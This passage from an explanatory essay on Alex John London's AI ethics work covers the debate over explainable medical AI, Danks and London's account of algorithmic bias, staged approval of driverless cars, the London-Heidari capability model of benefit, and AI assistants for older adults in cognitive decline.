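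Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose 200 patients have a treatable disease. A black-box system finds 190 of them and a simpler model finds 180. If doctors act on 80% of the black box's findings, 152 patients benefit. If they act on 95% of the simpler model's findings, 171 benefit. The simpler model misses 10 more cases but helps 19 more patients. The black box would help more patients than the simpler model only if doctors acted on more than 90% of its findings.

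London's standard already allows for this result. In 2019 he called for trials that measure clinical outcomes, and a trial that counted patients who recovered would favour the simpler model. The objection refutes the slogan that accuracy matters more than explanation, but not the procedure he recommends. It does affect which systems reach a trial, because if developers drop the simpler model early for scoring lower on stored images, nobody will find out that it would have helped more patients.

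Developers can also add an explanation to a black box afterwards, for instance by highlighting the part of a scan that most influenced the result. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together. Hatherley and colleagues reply that a highlighted area gives a doctor who disagrees with the system little reason to change her mind. Blackman and Veerapen cite research in which clinicians struggled to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. London's approach suggests settling the matter by testing doctors with and without the explanations.

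Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Rudin says that simpler models can match deep networks when the data consist of meaningful variables, as medical records often do, and that people who can understand a model can improve it. If she is right, the preference for interpretable models, which London called lethal, may often not reduce accuracy.

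Blackman and Veerapen reply that explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model cannot be more accurate than the best model overall. That is true, but the two could be equally accurate, and the argument concerns the best possible models rather than the ones developers can build. London needs only the weaker claim that interpretability sometimes reduces accuracy, since a blanket rule requiring it would then sometimes harm patients.

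### Patients who want reasons

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that the comparison with lithium fails. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but she knows why she chose it for this patient and can compare the patient with the people in the trials. If a black box recommends a treatment, she cannot tell which facts about the patient the recommendation depends on, so she cannot answer the patient's questions properly. Chan would allow black boxes only when the doctor can confirm the advice independently or when the patient is in dire straits.

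Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can also compare her patient with the people in a system's training data. This reply is reasonable for a diagnostic tool with good test results. Chan's worry is more serious for a system that proposes treatments no trial has examined for the patient's illness, but London's rules would also keep such a system out of routine use.

Funer (2022) takes a middle position in *The Deception of Certainty*, arguing that accuracy is often enough but that many decisions also depend on what the patient values. For those decisions, the doctor must be able to give reasons the patient can question.

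The demand for reasons is strongest when a decision leaves someone without treatment. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, consider donated livers, where a patient who is passed over may die. Many countries rank patients with a formula that uses three blood measurements to estimate the risk of death. Britain's newer system uses 28 facts about donor and recipient, but officials can still work out how much each one counts. Neural networks may better predict which transplants will last, but they do not show how much each fact counts. Even if developers leave out a patient's home address or occupation, other data may carry the same information.

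London's argument is weakest here by his own standard of non-domination. Testing can show that a system works well on average and treats groups alike, but it cannot show an individual patient that her low ranking had a legitimate basis. Rueda and colleagues do not want to ban all opaque systems. They would worry less if three patients were waiting for three livers, since nobody would go without. They also report that most members of citizens' juries preferred accuracy to explainability in kidney transplantation. London opposes only a blanket rule, so his conclusion is consistent with an exception for scarce treatments.

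### New hospitals and developers' choices

The comparison with drugs has another weakness. A critic whom Blackman and Veerapen quote says that doctors can often apply the results of a drug trial elsewhere, whereas a model may fail in another hospital in the same city. One system outperformed eye specialists during development, but it could not grade many photographs taken in poor lighting at a Thai hospital. Blackman and Veerapen reply that the fault lies in the model and its training data, and that an explainable model can fail in the same way. London's demand for varied test data and continuing audit addresses the problem, but hospitals may have to keep repeating checks that a drug's users can largely leave to the original trial.

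In *Explainable machine learning practices*, Ratti and Graves (2022) accept London's view that doctors need not understand an algorithm's inner workings. They add that regulators cannot judge a system's reliability unless its developers document and justify how they built it. Different designs produce different results, and the choice between them often involves values. For example, developers who set a cancer test to raise fewer false alarms also accept more missed tumours. This point refines London's view, and the 2023 checklist partly addresses it by including a stated purpose and a standard for success.

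### Official guidance and general-purpose models

London sat on the World Health Organization's expert group, but the organization did not side with him against explainability. According to *World Health Organisation releases guidance on the ethics and governance* (2021), the third of six principles for health AI is to ensure "transparency, explainability, and intelligibility". In the guidance itself, WHO asks for explainability as far as possible, acknowledges that it may reduce accuracy, and calls for rigorous testing in the settings where people will use a system. This demand is softer than the blanket rule London attacked, but WHO does not rank testing above explanation as he does.

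In its 2024 guidance, WHO applied the six principles to large multi-modal models. It recommended that developers design these models for well-defined tasks, with the accuracy and reliability each task needs, and that independent auditors examine them after large-scale release.

General-purpose models are hard to fit into London's scheme, which begins with a specific use. The same chatbot can interpret a rash, suggest a dose and draft a letter, and nobody can run a trial for every question it might get. McCradden and colleagues left generative models to future work. A hospital could test one use, such as summarising records when patients go home. But staff and patients could still ask the model about anything else, and its developer might replace it before the trial ended.

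The evidence for tools already in use is also thin. London co-wrote, with many others, *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), the report of a summit that the medical journal *JAMA* held in October 2024. According to the summary in Medical Economics, *JAMA medicine is flying blind on AI* (2025), AI has spread through nearly every layer of health care, but evidence of its real-world value remains scarce. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) gives one reason from the summit, that much health AI falls outside conventional regulation.

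A medical AI system can outperform physicians in a study and still fall short of London's standard. Microsoft AI published one such study in *Science* in October 2026 and described it that month in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reported that the system was right 83% of the time on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it reported scores of 80% for the system and 47% for physicians.

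The study meets London's demand that researchers test people and machines on the same task, and the gap between their results is large. But no patient's care depended on the answers, so the results cannot show whether the system would improve patients' health. They are a strong reason to run a trial in which some doctors use the system and others work as usual, and researchers count the missed diagnoses, needless tests and deaths among each group's patients.

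## Bias, safety and benefit in AI: work with Danks and Heidari

London's case for testing leaves open what testers should look for. A system can be accurate but unfair, or safe but useless to the people who have it. London addressed these questions in papers with David Danks on bias and driverless cars, and in a paper with Hoda Heidari on benefit.

### Bias as departure from a standard

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) agreed that such worries were real but thought people were using the word "bias" for several different problems. They defined bias neutrally, as a departure from a standard, which may be statistical (the true average of a population), legal (a ban on using certain information) or moral (a norm of fair treatment).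 A system can meet the statistical standard and break the moral one, or the reverse.

They illustrate this with American jobs. When they wrote, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, but the statistics alone don't show whether either is a moral bias. That depends on what caused the difference and on what a fair distribution would be.

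Danks and London then list five ways in which bias can enter a system.

| Source | How the bias arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples do not match the intended use | A car meant for the whole United States learns only from Pittsburgh and picks up local driving habits |
| Algorithmic focus | The system uses information it should not, or ignores information that would help | A hiring model uses a characteristic that the law puts off limits |
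| Processing | The procedure pushes results away from what the data alone suggest | An ethical filter stops a weapon from firing near a protected historical site |
| Transfer to a new context | People use the system somewhere it was not meant for | A company sells its American car in Britain, where people drive on the left |
| Interpretation | Users misread the output | Guards treat a score for uncertainty about someone's identity as the probability that the person is dangerous |

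The hospitals that used predicted costs to decide who should get extra care made a mistake of the last kind.

Some statistical bias is useful. Suppose a health service wants to estimate the death rate at a hospital that has done only ten operations. One death gives a rate of 10% and no deaths gives 0%, so the raw figure depends heavily on luck. Statisticians often pull such figures towards the national average. This biases the estimate but can make it more accurate, because an estimate's expected squared error equals its squared bias plus its variance (a measure of how much it varies from sample to sample). An unbiased estimate with a variance of 9 has an expected squared error of 9, while one with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 has an expected squared error of 5.

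A statistical bias can also correct a moral one. Danks and London imagine a system that will guide decisions about who gets health care. If one group has long received too little care, a model trained on accurate records may help keep it that way. Developers might therefore train the model on data that reflect a fairer distribution than the real one. It would then describe current care less accurately but be a less biased guide to what the health service should do.

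Danks and London consider a driverless car that protects its passengers ahead of people outside. Anyone who thinks every life should count equally will call the car biased. But if people would trust only cars like this, and if driverless cars would greatly reduce road deaths, society might have good reason to accept the bias.

This account makes accusations of bias more precise but doesn't say which standard should take priority. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* leaves open, for example, whether an employer may use gender to predict job performance if it is only a proxy for a relevant trait that is hard to measure. Under this account, a car trained only in Pittsburgh is biased if its maker intends it for the whole country, but not if its maker intends it for Pittsburgh, so a company could answer complaints by narrowing the stated purpose afterwards. To prevent that, someone outside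 the company has to fix the purpose in advance and check that the car is used only for that purpose.

### Driverless cars and approval in stages

Danks and London wanted a regulator with that power. The rules for ordinary cars can set a pass mark for a brake test because the tester knows the speed and the road surface. A short driving test is enough for people because examiners assume that someone who manages a simple course can cope elsewhere. London and Danks (2018) argued in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* that neither method works for a driverless car. A driver using cruise control judges whether the road is suitable, but a driverless car has to recognise roadworks or a flooded street for itself and respond appropriately. Regulators can't set a pass mark for every such situation because nobody can list them all.

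They compared the problem to that of a new drug, whose effects depend on many factors that nobody fully knows. They proposed that regulators approve an "ensemble", an idea they took from London's work with Kimmelman. An ensemble includes the hardware, the software and the developer's assumptions about where the vehicle will go and what it will meet there. A delivery truck that runs between an airport and a few depots would need new tests if it had to reach any address in a city, because it would then belong to a different ensemble.

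Testing would begin in simulations and on closed courses, where developers vary the conditions to find out when the vehicle fails. It would then move to public roads under close watch, starting with easy conditions. Finally, engineers would supervise the vehicle in its intended setting, record each time they had to intervene, and measure its reliability. Rea (2017), in *Model Driverless Car Regulations After Drug Approval Process, AI Ethics Experts Argue*, reported that Danks and London had earlier called the simulations "pre-clinical trials" and the first road tests "in-human" studies, with trained people aboard as "co-pilots".

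The regulator would approve the vehicle only for conditions in which it had met its targets. It could demand all the data from design and testing, as long as it protected trade secrets, and it could order changes after approval.

London and Danks give little weight to claims such as two million miles without an accident, because the total does not show where the car drove. A rough calculation supports their point. If crashes happen at a steady rate and a car has none in n miles, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Two million miles without a crash therefore suggest a rate below about 1.5 crashes per million miles. But if the car drove only 20,000 of those miles in snow, its rate in snow could be as high as about 150 per million.

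The comparison with drugs is weakest on consent, because patients agree to join a drug trial but pedestrians don't agree to cross in front of a test car as part of an experiment. London and Danks accept that this concern is legitimate, but reply that some learning on public roads is unavoidable and that a regulator who can halt a test can act on the public's behalf. This reply is incomplete by the standards of London's own research ethics, which treats research as a voluntary scheme and does not let oversight replace consent. He could have drawn on his test for reasonable risk. Nobody asks pedestrians whether they accept learner drivers, so a test car might be acceptable if informed experts could reasonably believe it was no more dangerous than the traffic around it. Until the evidence supported that belief, the car would need a trained driver at the wheel.

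Software updates are another difficulty because, unlike a pill, a car's software keeps changing after approval. London and Danks want a new evaluation whenever any part of the ensemble changes. Unless the regulator can quickly separate minor changes from important ones, it may delay updates that fix dangerous faults.

California has adopted something close to their plan. Since 2018 the state has issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and putting cars into public use, and companies must state the conditions their cars can handle. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. The state also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, a good reason to give regulators the power to demand data. Federal rules were much further from the plan in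 2025. Manufacturers certified their own vehicles against national standards, and the federal safety agency relied on crash reports and recalls to deal with problems later.

### A formal model of benefit

London and Heidari (2023) pointed out that about half of the ethical frameworks for AI do not mention benefit. *Beneficent Intelligence*, their paper, published in *Minds and Machines* in 2024, sets out a mathematical model of benefit. The model starts from the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges people's well-being by what they are really able to do and be.

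In the model, what a woman does and is, b, depends on her resources x, her own characteristics c, the society she lives in, s, and the way she uses what she has, f:

b = f(x; s, c)

To read library books, for example, she needs a way to get to the library, the ability to see and read, and a society that provides libraries and lets her in. An AI system can add to her resources. Her freedom, Q, is the set of all values of b she could choose. A smaller set, Q*, contains only the options that keep her above a minimum level of every basic capability, such as health, relationships and control over her surroundings. London and Heidari hold that everyone is entitled to at least one option in Q*.

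They also use a function, v, to show how well each option serves the woman's own considered goals. They do not assume that people can measure everything in their lives on one scale, so v scores each goal separately. If she cares most about her family and her painting, for example, each gets its own score.

| Option | Family | Painting |
|---|---|---|
| A: move in with her daughter | 8 | 3 |
| B: stay in her own house | 5 | 7 |
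| C: move to a distant flat | 4 | 6 |

C is worse than B for both goals, so she has no reason to choose it. A and B are both among her best options, since neither is better than the other for both goals.

London and Heidari set two conditions that every permissible interaction must meet. It must not take away a person's last option above the basic minimum, and if it removes one of her best options, it must leave her another that is at least as good for every goal. A system that removed C would meet the second condition, but one that removed B without a substitute would not.

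A system can provide a meaningful benefit in either of two ways. It may improve someone's basic capabilities, as when it helps rescuers find people in collapsed buildings. Or it may improve her best options without making any of them worse. Help with shopping and cooking might give the woman more time to paint and raise B's scores to 5 and 8. A smart speaker that just saves her from picking up her phone brings only a weak benefit. Even a meaningful benefit is not enough to make a system permissible. For example, a monitor that protects her health may still destroy the privacy on which her best options depend.

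London and Heidari use a similar monitor to explain several wrongs an AI system can help people commit. A son who installs one for his mother's safety, although she cares more about privacy, is being unjustifiably paternalistic. If he threatens to stop helping her unless she accepts it, he coerces her, and if he hides how much it records, he deceives her. A company that designed the monitor to make money from her data, without regard to her interests, would exploit her.

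Domination, the broadest of the five wrongs, occurs when someone has enough power over a person's information or circumstances to get the choice he wants from her, whatever she values. His aim need not be money or her welfare. London and Heidari's example is someone who decides what political information a social media platform displays and uses that power to build support for a movement.

### Considered values and passing preferences

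Developers often align an AI system with its users by training it to give the answers that people choose or rate highly. London and Heidari think this can miss what matters, because a choice may express a passing preference rather than a considered value. For example, an older man who panics after a scam call might tell his assistant to buy gift cards. An assistant that followed his preference would buy them, even if he lost the savings he needed for the life he wants.

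This does not mean the assistant should usually overrule him. London and Heidari allow paternalism only if whoever interferes knows what he would choose if well informed, he lacks a relevant fact, there is no way to tell him in time, and the interference does him no more harm than it prevents. They expect mistakes about other people's values to be common. They prefer that he set up a block on such purchases while he is calm.

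The difference is smaller for developers who aim at the preferences people would have after reflection. Even so, the model adds a guaranteed minimum and does not let a gain for one goal cancel a loss for another.

That strictness is a problem when a system replaces something instead of adding a choice. Suppose a clinic replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot. For a patient who cares about her health and about human company, the old service scored 6 on both, and the new one scores 9 on health and 5 on company. If she has no other option as good as the old service for both goals, the change is impermissible, even if she would gladly accept it. Few changes that affect thousands of people could pass this test. London and Heidari leave whose interests should come first to later work on justice.

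The 2023 version's formula for improving basic capabilities also has a gap. It compares the options above the minimum that someone had before with those she has afterwards. If she had none before, there is nothing to compare, so a system that lifts her above the minimum does not count as an improvement, even though London and Heidari consider this the most significant kind of benefit. They could repair the formula by adding that a change from no options above the minimum to some is always an improvement.

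### When an older adult can no longer use the system

The model covers competent adults with settled values at a single moment. In *Avoiding a Bridge to Nowhere* (2026), London, Mai Lee Chang and colleagues consider older adults in cognitive decline. They define an "agency transfer point" as the point at which a person can no longer perform an important task and someone else must take responsibility for it. AI might delay that point, though people would still reach it if their decline continued. London and his co-authors say that safe and effective systems of this kind do not yet exist.

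A widower might rely on an AI assistant to pay his bills and manage his medicines. In the model, the assistant is a resource that makes up for his weakening memory and so preserves the options he values. Eventually he might no longer understand its questions or notice its mistakes. By then he may be living alone, with nobody ready to take over, and could quickly fall below the basic minimum. If the assistant kept following his instructions, it might act on preferences that no longer reflect his values, but if it made the decisions itself, he would depend on its guesses about those values.

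London and his co-authors discuss requiring people to plan for this before using such a system. AI-CARING's *When AI Can No Longer Help* (2024), announcing a talk by London, describes one version, an "advance directive" in which users name the person they want to take over. The widower could then choose that person while he was still able to. The 2026 paper also discusses how conversational AI might help people make these plans and what role it might have after someone else takes over part of their care.

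If the plan is compulsory, refusing the assistant to the widower when he understands the risks but does not want to name anyone looks like the unjustified paternalism that London and Heidari condemn. The requirement would also exclude people who have nobody to name, and they may need the help most. A professional guardian could take that role, but only if the user trusted a stranger with his affairs.

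Even a good plan may not settle whom an AI agent should work for as an older adult's mind declines, a question Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied. They point out that trust becomes complicated when the agent may need to report something the older adult wants to keep private. A directive could address this by stating what the agent may report, to whom and at what stage.

### Biosecurity and catastrophic risk

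London and Heidari argue that their conditions would also help prevent AI catastrophes, because a system that respects people's basic interests and life plans is less likely to do them serious harm. That depends on whether developers can make a powerful system obey the conditions, and the model does not include a method for this. London addresses the risks of the most advanced AI most directly in a 2024 chapter, "'Emergent Abilities,' AI, and Biosecurity", in a Nuclear Threat Initiative book on discouraging bioweapons. "Emergent abilities" usually means skills that large AI models have and smaller ones lack, and researchers disagree about how to define and measure them. The dispute matters for biosecurity because tests on a small model might not reveal a dangerous skill that a larger one would have. According to Carnegie Mellon University, London also contributed to the Initiative's guidance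 on assessing the biosecurity risks of research before funding it. His February 2024 working paper, "Accountability for Responsible AI Practices", concerns the ethical responsibilities of senior leaders.
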